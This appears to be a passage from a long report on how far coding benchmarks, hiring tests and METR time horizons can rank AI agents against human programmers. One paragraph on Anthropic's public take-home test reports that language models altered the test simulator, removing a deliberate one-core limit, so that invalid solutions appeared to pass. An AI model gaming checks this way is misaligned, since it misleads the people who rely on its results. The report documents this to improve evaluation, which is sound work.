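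The human record also comes from a group smaller than 1,000, and a smaller group's record tends to be easier to beat. Most of the 1,000 applicants had probably taken the four-hour version, because Hume introduced the two-hour version after testing Opus 4 in the spring of 2025, and Anthropic announced Opus 4.5 that November. Anthropic has not published how many applicants took the shorter version.

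Hume's hint matters most for the ordinary session. The agent had already stopped at an apparent limit when Hume told it that a much better score was possible, which meant the limit wasn't real. It therefore had some expert help in reaching the tie at 1,790 cycles. Hume doesn't mention a hint in the harness runs, so they are better evidence of what the model could do alone, although they used more computing power.

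The short time limit favoured the agent. People typically spent half of the two hours understanding the problem, which left only the other half to improve the program. Given unlimited time, the best human was still ahead in January 2026, though Anthropic disclosed only that this person's result was "substantially better" than 1,363 cycles. People also overtook agents when METR extended the time limit on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks.

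This seems to conflict with a footnote in the launch announcement two months earlier, where Anthropic wrote that without a time limit, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had "matched the best-ever human candidate". The two accounts are consistent only if Anthropic meant the best human result within two hours.

#### Have later models passed the best human?

A later model has gone well below 1,363 cycles. Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* describes a public leaderboard, unaffiliated with Anthropic, that lists Claude Fable 5 at 999 cycles after a single four-hour run. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1,378 in three hours. GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, reached 1,990 after three hours and 1,404 after 48 hours of repeated attempts. For comparison, sambhavg reported 1,218 cycles in February 2026.

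Fable 5's result is 27% below the best that Anthropic had reported for Opus 4.5, so it may well have passed the human record too. Nobody outside Anthropic can check, because the company has not published that record. The leaderboard's figures are also single runs that others may not be able to reproduce. The test has been public since January 2026 and people have written about their solutions, so a newer model may have seen some of them in training.

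Even a cycle count needs checking. On the first day after the release, Anthropic received several solutions below 1,300 cycles, but all were invalid because a language model had changed the tests to make the problem easier. For example, the simulator supports several processor cores, so a model may write a program that uses them. When the program runs no faster, the model may treat the one-core limit as a bug and remove it, although Anthropic had set that limit on purpose. The leaderboard now generates the program in one step and runs it in a separate simulator that entrants cannot alter.

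### The replacement test

Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume thought a ban would be hard to enforce, and he wanted applicants to show what they could add to AI's work, as they would on the job. Another idea was to require applicants to do much better than Claude Code alone. But the agent worked so quickly that applicants trying to guide it might never keep up with it, and their best strategy might be to just watch.

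Hume first based a new problem on one of the harder optimisations the company had needed, rearranging data in a chip's memory. Opus 4.5 found a shortcut that Hume had missed. Hume changed the problem to block the shortcut, but the model solved that version too when it had more time to reason. Engineers have struggled with similar problems on many kinds of chip, so Hume concluded that the model had plenty of relevant training data.

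The next attempt used puzzles, inspired by programming games, in which applicants write the shortest programs they can with a tiny, unusual instruction set. Applicants get no debugging tools, so they have to decide whether building some is worth the time. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle Hume tried on it. Hume then wrote more and checked that colleagues less familiar with the problem could still beat the model. Early scores correlated well with the quality of applicants' past work, but Hume regretted losing the realism of the original test.

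The new test may be good at ranking applicants, but it would be a biased way to rank Opus 4.5 among them. Hume chose the puzzles because the model did badly on them, so its low rank was partly a result of that choice. The second version of the original test had a milder form of this bias against Opus 4. If a company keeps revising a test to stay ahead of AI, people will outscore the current models on each version until a new model arrives.

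### Figures from companies that sell hiring tests

Companies that sell programming tests to employers have far more human results than Anthropic, but they also have a commercial interest in the comparison.

CodeSignal's *AI vs. human engineers* dates from just after the release of OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, so its results are now mainly of historical interest. The company ran AI models on 159 versions of its hiring tests, most of which need 40 to 60 lines of code in a single file, and compared their results with those from more than 500,000 timed human sessions. Most of the models beat the average applicant, but applicants in the top 20% beat every model. o1-preview, the best model, failed some questions that applicants solved in a quarter of their attempts.

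If scores follow a bell curve, the average applicant is at the 50th percentile and the average member of the top 20% is at about the 92nd, so a model that scores between them could be almost anywhere in the upper half. CodeSignal had data from half a million sessions and could have counted how many people each model beat. Instead, it attributed the top applicants' lead to human intuition and creativity, which the test did not measure separately, and promoted its own test of how well applicants work with AI.

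Codility, another seller of hiring tests, did publish percentiles. *COMPASS* (Meaden, Jarosz and colleagues, 2025) compared three models with 393,150 human submissions on 50 problems from the company's public contests, held between 2011 and 2021. The human submissions came from contest entrants, not job applicants. OpenAI's o4-mini-high averaged the 97.8th percentile, Gemini 2.5 Pro the 96.3rd and Claude Opus 4 the 76.6th.

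Like Morris and colleagues, Meaden and colleagues used a bell curve to estimate how many people scored below each model, instead of counting them. But the human scores were far from a bell curve. Across the 50 problems, the average score was 23.31%, the median 9.35% and the standard deviation about 31. The table shows the estimates this shortcut gives for a problem with these figures.

| Score | Standard deviations from the average | Percentile by the shortcut | True percentile |
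|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.75 | 23 | 0, since nobody can score less |
| 9.35% (the median) | −0.45 | 33 | about 50 |
| 100% | 2.47 | 99.3 | depends on how many people got full marks |

If 8% of people solved a problem completely, the true percentile for a perfect score would be 92, not 99.3. Meaden and colleagues advise caution where human scores are skewed, and those in their data were, on average, strongly skewed. The problems were also between 4 and 14 years old, so the models' training data could have included solutions. The percentiles for the two leading models are therefore probably too high. The large gap between those models and Claude Opus 4 is more credible because all three attempted the same problems.

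### From a test score to a job

Employers use hiring tests because they expect high scorers to do the job well. A test's predictive validity is the correlation between people's scores and their later job performance, where 0 means the scores don't help predict performance and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

Anthropic's original test was a work-sample test, in which applicants do a small piece of the job. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, took their figure for such tests from an earlier review of 54 studies. The average correlation with job performance was 0.26. This understates the true relationship because measures of performance, such as supervisors' ratings, contain errors of their own. The standard correction is:

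**corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the performance measure)**

Sackett and colleagues assumed a reliability of 0.60 for supervisors' ratings, which raises 0.26 to 0.34. They assumed 0.80 for objective measures, which need less correction, and arrived at 0.33 overall. A widely cited 1998 summary gave a figure of 0.54, based on a much older review.

In 53 of the 54 studies, the people tested were already employees. If employers had already turned away the weakest applicants, the remaining people would differ less in skill, which tends to lower a correlation. Sackett and colleagues argue that this effect is usually small in studies of employees and did not correct for it, so the correlation of 0.33 may be somewhat low for applicants.

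The figure also varies between workplaces. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up for employers, gives 0.21 as the lower end of the range that should contain 80% of true values. Structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same planned questions, had the highest average validity, at 0.42.

We predict a person's job performance by multiplying their distance from the average test score by the test's validity. Someone at the 99th percentile of a work-sample test is 2.33 standard deviations above the average. With a validity of 0.33, their expected job performance is 2.33 × 0.33 = 0.77 standard deviations above the average, which is about the 78th percentile. The next table repeats the calculation for other values, assuming that both test scores and job performance follow bell curves.

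| Validity | Expected job percentile of someone at the 90th on the test | Expected job percentile of someone at the 99th on the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 (low end of the range) | 61 | 69 |
| 0.33 (average) | 66 | 78 |
| 0.54 (the 1998 figure) | 76 | 90 |

Individuals vary widely around these expectations. With a validity of 0.33, about one in five people at the 99th percentile of the test would be below average at the job. The top scorer among 1,000 applicants would typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above average on the test, but even that person's expected job performance would be only at about the 86th percentile.

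Anthropic's test may predict job performance better than most. The company hired the test's early top scorer, who soon found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from university with a good score but little on their CVs. But these are a few successes among people the company chose to hire. Hume gives no correlation between scores and job performance, and nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done.

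### Why the calculation fails for an agent

The correlation of 0.33 comes from studies of people, so we can't use the same formula to conclude that an agent at the 99th percentile of a hiring test would be at the 78th percentile of employees. The correlation depends on how people's abilities tend to occur together, and an agent's skills can be much more uneven.

Sackett and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.38 between people's work-sample scores and their general cognitive ability. An engineer who can speed up an unfamiliar program in two hours has probably also learned to track down obscure faults and to notice when a request makes no sense. The test doesn't measure these skills, but its scores help to predict them. Similarly, a mental arithmetic test might help predict which human applicants would make good accountants, but a pocket calculator's perfect score would be no reason to expect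 it to do an accountant's job better than average.

An agent is far more versatile than a calculator, but it can still get the same score as a person by a different method. Hume had worked out a solution to the data-rearranging problem from first principles, whereas Claude could draw on a lot of existing work on similar problems. Equal scores on that task would be poor evidence that a person and an agent would do equally well on a problem without such existing work, and results on the puzzles that replaced it supported this.

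The COMPASS results also show that whether an agent's programs are correct can be unrelated to the quality of their code. The correlation between passing the correctness tests and getting a good automated rating for code quality was −0.01 for o4-mini-high's programs and 0.36 for Claude Opus 4's, so a correct program was some evidence of tidy code only when Claude Opus 4 wrote it. Codility had no quality ratings for the human programs, so the study can't show how either model compares with people on code quality.

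The formula could also underestimate an agent. It pulls a person's expected job performance towards the average partly because a very high test score usually includes some luck, but repeated runs can average out an agent's luck. The formula also doesn't account for an agent's ability to work through the night or run as many copies at once. The agent's job percentile could be well above or well below 78, and we can't tell which from the human correlation.

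In January 2026, soon after Opus 4.5 had matched or beaten every applicant's two-hour score, Anthropic was still hiring performance engineers. Hume reported that the company's performance engineers still had plenty to do. Their work had shifted towards difficult debugging, designing systems, checking that systems were correct, and simplifying code that Claude had written. Hume found these skills hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared background.

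A hiring test is better evidence about an agent when its tasks are part of the job. Personnel psychologists distinguish between a test that samples the work and one that is a sign of some underlying quality the work requires. Anthropic's original test, taken as a sample, supports a narrow claim about Opus 4.5: it could speed up a small program on an unfamiliar simulated chip, within two hours, at least as well as the best applicants. That claim doesn't depend on whether people who do well on the test also do well at the job. The replacement puzzles resemble the job much less, so they are mainly a sign. They are useful for hiring if people who solve them well also tend to be good performance engineers, but an agent that learned to solve them might not be good at performance engineering.

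## What do human completion times say about where an agent ranks?

A contest or hiring test no longer separates agents once they outscore everyone who took it. METR, which also ran the two productivity trials, instead times people on a large set of tasks to measure how hard the tasks are. It then finds each agent's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes half the time.

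An agent's two-hour horizon does not rank it against people, and the human data METR has collected so far could not support such a ranking.

### From working times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 automatically scored tasks, which METR later expanded to 228. The shortest, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password, take a person a few seconds. Converting data from one format to another takes about an hour, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes about eight hours, and the longest tasks take up to 30.

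METR first works out the length of each task. Suppose five people try a task. Three finish it, in one, two and four hours, and two give up. METR leaves out the two failures and takes the geometric mean of the other three times, which means multiplying them together and taking the cube root. The cube root of 1 × 2 × 4 is 2, so this is a two-hour task. The ordinary average would be 2 hours 20 minutes, because it gives more weight to the slowest person.

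The agent then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))**

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's horizon, and β sets how quickly the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response curve with human working time in place of estimated difficulty, so the agent has a 50% chance of success when t equals h.

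The invented agent below made 20 attempts at tasks of each length.

| Task length | Successes | Success rate | Rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 17 of 20 | 85% | 85% |
| 1 hour | 13 of 20 | 65% | 64% |
| 4 hours | 7 of 20 | 35% | 36% |
| 16 hours | 3 of 20 | 15% | 15% |

The best fit has h = 2 hours and β = 0.585, so the agent has a two-hour horizon even though none of its tasks was two hours long. Its 80% horizon on the same curve is about 23 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

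The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

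### Why a horizon is not a percentile

METR's calculation uses human results only to assign each task a length. It doesn't give any person a score, so it can't rank the agent against human programmers.

A rough calculation shows that the horizon gives little information about rank. It uses a hypothetical long test made up entirely of two-hour tasks. An agent with a two-hour horizon solves half of them, each well within the time limit. The other assumptions are that every programmer could solve every task eventually, that working times on a task follow a lognormal curve with one standard deviation equal to a factor of 2.3, and that 63% of the variation comes from lasting differences between people, as it did on the Personal Software Process course.

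| Time allowed per task | Tasks the median programmer solves | Agent's percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9% | 85 |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50 |
| 4 hours | 91% | 15 |
| 8 hours | over 99% | 2 |

The agent has the same horizon in every row. Human failures would change the figures again. If half of all attempts failed no matter how much time people had, the median programmer would solve only about half of the tasks, even with eight hours for each, and the agent would rank far above the 2nd percentile.

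To calculate a real percentile, METR would need many people to attempt the same tasks under the same time limit, and it would need to count their failures. Each person would also need to attempt enough tasks to earn a meaningful score, or METR would need a statistical model to compare people who had attempted different tasks. The original tasks took more than 800 human attempts and 2,529 hours of work, but produced only three or four successful times for a typical longer task. Ten times as many attempts would take about 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person.

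### The people METR timed

Most of METR's baseliners were contractors who worked in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They averaged about five years of relevant experience, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners. METR recorded their screens, and it did not allow AI tools on most of the longer tasks. METR's own employees supplied the times for tasks of less than a minute.

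This group is probably stronger than the profession as a whole, but Thomas Kwa wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. If METR had timed those engineers instead, every task would have had a shorter completion time, and every agent would have had a shorter horizon.

The number of attempts is also small. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports about four per task in the expanded set. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few valid human results and used an expert's value instead. Even four successful times leave a wide margin of error. If people's times vary by the factor of 2.3 assumed above, a task that four people completed in a geometric mean of two hours could have a true length anywhere from about 53 minutes to 4.5 hours, at 95% confidence. Random errors like these partly cancel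 out over 228 tasks, but choosing the wrong group of people would shift all the tasks in the same direction, and averaging would not remove that error.

#### Contractors and maintainers

METR found how large that error could be when it tested people and models on problems from one of its own code repositories. The repository's maintainers had already fixed the problems in their normal work. METR gave some of the same problems to outside contractors, and maintainers graded the results, with a score of 1 meaning the change was ready to use as is.

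| Problem | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's grade | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 | 16 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 | 5.5 |
| 9, second part (slightly altered) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1 | 14 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 | 18.6 |

Kwa and colleagues summarise this as contractors taking 5 to 18 times as long. At that ratio, a two-hour horizon in contractor time would be about 7 to 24 minutes in maintainer time. Four pairs of times are too few for a reliable conversion, and the contractor's work on problem 8 still needed changes when timing ended. But even a much smaller gap would matter. A company that used newcomers' times to compare an agent with the developers who maintain its product would greatly overestimate the agent.

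The models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Problem 11 required simple comments in ten files, which took a maintainer five minutes. The three models METR tested never completed it in about 30 attempts, which is less surprising given the contractors' time of 93 minutes. Kwa and colleagues concluded that horizons may correspond better to the work of someone who doesn't know the project.

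Contractors often struggled because they didn't know the tools the project used, while the models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase. A contractor's time can therefore predict a model's success fairly well on average but very poorly on a particular task.

### Comparing success rates

Kwa and colleagues also applied METR's method to the baseliners themselves, fitting the same curve to their successes and failures, and got a human time horizon of about 1.5 hours. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 110 minutes, longer than the human one.

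METR considers the human time horizon of 1.5 hours far too low. It paid people to spend up to eight hours on a task, so it expected a horizon of around eight hours. But the payment scheme rewarded success and speed, so a contractor who was stuck could earn more by guessing or by giving up and moving on to another task. Other contractors lacked the right expertise or stopped for unrecorded reasons. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. The 1.5-hour figure therefore partly reflects how long contractors had a financial reason to keep trying.

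There is still a good argument for using human success rates. People also become less reliable as tasks get longer, so requiring an agent to succeed half the time at every length is arbitrary. Extending the baseliners' success curve to month-long tasks gives a predicted success rate of only about 3%. An agent that succeeded 10% of the time would fall well short of a one-month horizon but be more reliable than the people. The alternative is to compare the agent's curve directly with the baseliners' and find the task length at which people become more reliable than the agent.

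Comparing an agent's reliability with that of human programmers can give a very different result from its 50% horizon. GPT-5 was more reliable than METR's baseliners on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours, roughly twice its 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, that limit was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years.

Nobody should take that number literally, and the formula for the crossing point explains where it comes from. If a is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task and β is the slope of the curve as before, the curves cross at:

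**log₂ of the crossing time = (a for the agent − a for people) / (β for the agent − β for people)**

The curve for Opus 4.5 was almost parallel to the human one, so small changes in the data could greatly shift the point where they crossed. If better-motivated people had succeeded about twice as often on the longest tasks, that point would have fallen to about 36 minutes. METR's baselines are therefore too weak to establish whether Opus 4.5 was more reliable than a skilled, motivated contractor.

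This comparison counts failures, so it is closer to a percentile than the ordinary horizon is. But it only shows whether the agent beat the average attempt, not how many baseliners it outperformed.

### How well human time measures difficulty

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with results from 26 models on the 228 tasks. They replaced METR's straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time with a curve that could bend but never fall, then checked how well the curve predicted results on groups of tasks they had left out of the fitting.

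Their curve predicted better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures. It rises fairly steadily but is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so in that range a task that took people ten times as long was hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

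The correction matters most for models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models in the data, the curved and straight versions nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian also assumed that the tasks represent real work and that METR had measured human times well, so their result doesn't resolve the objections about who the baseliners were.

Repeated attempts at the same tasks give more evidence that working time leaves out much of what makes a task hard for an AI model. If METR's straight-line model were right and repeated attempts were independent, an AI model would have succeeded every time or failed every time on about 60% of its tasks. The actual figure was 83%. GPT-5's results on tasks of around two hours fit this pattern. Two agents with the same horizon could therefore succeed at quite different tasks.

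#### Errors in the human times

METR's method treats the human completion time for each task as exactly known. A second reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), dropped that assumption and allowed for small numbers of attempts, failed attempts and tasks that nobody had completed. This widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%.

Other changes had larger effects. If all the human times were wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a two-hour horizon could become 52 minutes or 4.6 hours. Including failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, which would turn two hours into 2.6 to 2.9 hours. This makes sense because someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task would take them longer than that. The task then counts as longer, and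 an agent that solves it gets more credit.

How far to take this correction is debatable. METR left failures out because many happened for reasons that wouldn't apply to a model, such as boredom, and the time at which someone quit to earn more elsewhere is poor evidence of the task's length. But leaving out all failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. The choice of average also matters. Kwa estimated that using the ordinary average of successful times instead of the geometric mean would increase estimated task lengths by about 25%.

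The estimated rate of progress is much more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor too, so the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same.

This protection fails if the error grows or shrinks with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look too short compared with easy ones. An error that varies with task length may also have affected a check that Kwa and colleagues ran on SWE-bench Verified. That benchmark's task lengths are estimates for an engineer who has had a few hours to learn the codebase, and they were too short for METR's contractors, especially on the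 easiest tasks. Horizons appeared to double every 70 days on that benchmark, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from the same period.

### Rank and the time allowed

In the calculation above, the agent's percentile fell as people got more time. RE-Bench, which METR released in November 2024, showed the same effect with real experts. It has seven tasks in machine learning research, such as repairing a damaged language model or speeding up a program on a graphics chip. People had eight hours to get the best score they could, rather than stopping at a target, so METR could compare them with agents at different points in that time.

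| Total time per task | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

These are ratios of scores, not percentiles, but agents were ahead of experts in the first row and behind them in the last. A company could have announced that agents were better or worse than experts at AI research, depending on which row it quoted. The 32 hours were a total over separate attempts, so the last row doesn't show what either side could do with four uninterrupted working days. The experts were also allowed to use AI tools, which may have raised their scores.

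People do badly under short limits partly because they start slowly, as applicants did on Anthropic's hiring test. METR watched recordings of 50 human attempts at its other tasks. On tasks lasting 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. An agent reads the same material in seconds. With a longer limit, this advantage shrinks and the ranking depends on who can keep improving the solution.

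The agents of 2024 stopped improving early, but newer ones keep improving for longer. On Anthropic's test, the best person with unlimited time was still ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2026. At the 2026 AtCoder heuristic final, none of 12 elite programmers caught OpenAI's system in two days. These comparisons involved different tasks and different people, and neither tested people and agents at several fixed time limits, as RE-Bench did. They suggest that people now need well over eight hours to overtake agents on problems with a clear score, but they don't show how much longer.

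### Longer tasks in 2026

METR's published horizons have grown from seconds to days. The table shows some of the main estimates.

| Model | Release year | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval, where reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| o3 | 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
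| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The estimates come from different versions of the task set, but this probably matters little. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the larger set, the new horizons generally fell within the old margins of error.

The intervals are a bigger problem because strong models succeed at nearly everything in the set, so the 50% point depends on a handful of very long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) adds that the human times for those tasks are also the most likely to be guesses. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally. In May 2026, METR began warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

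METR responded with a new set of tests on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, acknowledge in the full title that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". The update added more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.4 times a year from 2019 to early 2025, when they doubled every seven months or so on average.

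Human times for week-long tasks are difficult to obtain. Four people attempting one task would need about a month of working time in total, and some would fail. For earlier tasks without usable human times, METR used experts' estimates, the times of people checking that the task worked, or the times for similar tasks. Such estimates can support a claim that a model's horizon is days instead of hours, but they are a weak basis for a precise figure, and they contain even less information than the earlier baselines about how people differ. If the estimates for the new tasks were all double the true times, the latest horizons would be doubled too, an error equal to 3.6 months of progress at the current rate.

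The models did worse when the work required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new evaluations for AI systems. METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. Such tasks are hard to place on a scale of human time, because someone can spend a week on an evaluation and still produce a useless one. Ranking the models by percentile among human programmers would suit these tasks better, if METR had work from enough people and the judges didn't know which work came from a model.

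In-house company data also give much shorter horizons than METR's chart suggests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that, at 80% success, estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. Naam had to convert scores from another index into METR horizons, which adds error, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. But shorter horizons on company tasks are plausible, because Kwa and colleagues had already found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length.

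## How well do coding benchmarks stand for a developer's job?

Even an accurate percentile on METR's tasks or on SWE-bench would rank an agent only at those tasks. A statement like "works at the level of a senior engineer" is about a job, and a benchmark score supports it only if four more things are true:

1. The tasks are a fair sample of what developers do.
2. The score captures what makes the work good.
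3. The test conditions resemble those of the job.
4. The test leaves out nothing that would change the result.

With human applicants, employers can partly rely on the correlation between test scores and job performance. That correlation doesn't carry over to agents, so each step from benchmark score to job performance needs its own evidence.

### How much of the job do the tasks cover?

Most coding benchmarks test writing or repairing code, but developers also plan, attend meetings, answer questions and review each other's changes. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) cites research at Google for the estimate that developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review alone. A benchmark made up of bug fixes does not measure review.

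The same paper uses a score for one activity to support a claim about another. Monperrus argues that agents have made human review unnecessary, and calls SWE-bench, where the best agents solve more than 80% of tasks, the most direct evidence of what agents can do. But fixing a reported bug is different from noticing an unreported one in a colleague's change. Monperrus also cites studies of automated review, which are better evidence for the argument than SWE-bench. In one of them, many of the automated comments were about as good as those of trained reviewers.

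A weighted average shows how much the untested work can matter. Let w be the share of the job that is coding, c the agent's standing at coding and r its standing at everything else, both in standard deviations above the average developer. If ρ (rho) is the correlation between developers' skill at the two parts, then:

**overall standing = (w × c + (1 − w) × r) ÷ √(w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w)ρ)**

The square root adjusts for how much developers' averages vary. Suppose ρ is 0.5, skills follow bell curves, and an agent is at the 99th percentile for coding (c = 2.33). If coding is 40% of the job and the agent is at the 10th percentile for the rest (r = −1.28), its weighted average is 0.16. Dividing by the square root, 0.87, gives 0.19, or about the 57th percentile overall. The table shows results for other cases.

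| Agent's percentile at the rest of the job | Overall, if coding is 20% of the job | If coding is 40% | If coding is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | over 99 | over 99 | over 99 |
| 50 | 69 | 86 | 95 |
| 10 | 27 | 57 | 84 |
| 1 | 6 | 30 | 70 |

The coding shares are assumptions. Even if they are right, hours may be the wrong weights, because a security fault missed in a short review can do more harm than weeks of good coding can make up for.

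An average also lets strength at one activity make up for weakness at another, which real work doesn't always allow. Someone who never finds out what the client wants may write good code that doesn't meet the client's needs. If agents take over more of the coding, a growing share of the work left for people will be work that coding benchmarks omit.

### How SWE-bench scores a solution

Each SWE-bench task starts from an issue (a bug report or request) that the developers of an open-source Python project have already resolved. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. After the agent changes the code, the benchmark runs tests that the agent has not seen. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The rest already pass and should still pass, to check that the change has not broken anything else. The agent gets credit only if every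 test passes.

SWE-bench appeared in 2023, and GPT-4 solved about 1.7% of its tasks in an early set-up. For SWE-bench Verified, the 2024 version, engineers checked 1,699 of the original tasks, with three engineers per task, and OpenAI kept the 500 that seemed fair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score on that version had reached 80.9% by February 2026.

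None of these scores comes with a distribution of human scores, because each task uses the original developer's fix as the answer key and nobody else has to attempt the issue. That fix passes by definition. Each task therefore has only one human solution, usually from someone who knew the project and could revise the work after colleagues commented on it. At an hour per issue, testing 50 developers on all 500 issues would take 25,000 hours. Testing them on a sample would take less time, but the correct fixes are public, so someone would also have to stop participants from looking them up.

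### Faulty tests and remembered answers

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 after it examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% of the tasks had faults in the tests or the description that made those tasks extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable person.

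Many of the tests were too strict. In one task, a Python tool had to take type hints into account when drawing diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. Other tests checked for work that wasn't in the task description. In one case, the original developer had fixed three issues at once and the tests covered all three, but the task description included only one.

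The faulty tasks in the audit make up about 16% of the full 500. If all of them were impossible, a programmer who solved every other task would score about 84%.

Contamination, by contrast, raises scores. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the issue did not specify, and the model's reasoning mentioned that a later version of Django had introduced a parameter with that name. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description. Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

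These two errors would not cancel out in a ranking against people. Unfair tests lower scores overall, but a model that remembers a hidden function name can pass a test that requires it, while a developer who has never seen the fix has to guess the name.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while engineers, five to each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of all the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

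If that estimate is right, only about 70% of the tasks are sound, so at least ten points of the 80.3% must have come from broken ones. Some of those passes could reflect correct work, but others could come from memory, a lucky guess or weak tests that accept incomplete solutions.

One remedy for contamination is to keep adding new tasks. SWE-bench-Live continually collects recent issues, and *Switch-SWE* (2026) lists it at 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories, compared with 12 repositories for the original SWE-bench. As with contest problems, the protection is temporary, and newer tasks don't make the tests fairer. Developers write the tests in a pull request to check one change, so the tests often reject other good solutions. OpenAI now favours benchmarks that experienced developers write for testing models.

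### Would a maintainer accept the work?

Besides passing tests, a good change should be readable, follow the project's conventions, and come with its own documentation and tests. METR has twice compared automatic scores with human judgments of the whole solution.

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read 15 of its solutions and found none ready to merge into the project as it stood.

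Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and one did not work properly. Problems other than incorrect behaviour were about as common in these four as in the 11 that failed, although the sample is too small to draw much from this. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a solution that had passed. Such a solution would have saved a developer a good deal of work, but it was less complete than the benchmark's "pass" implied.

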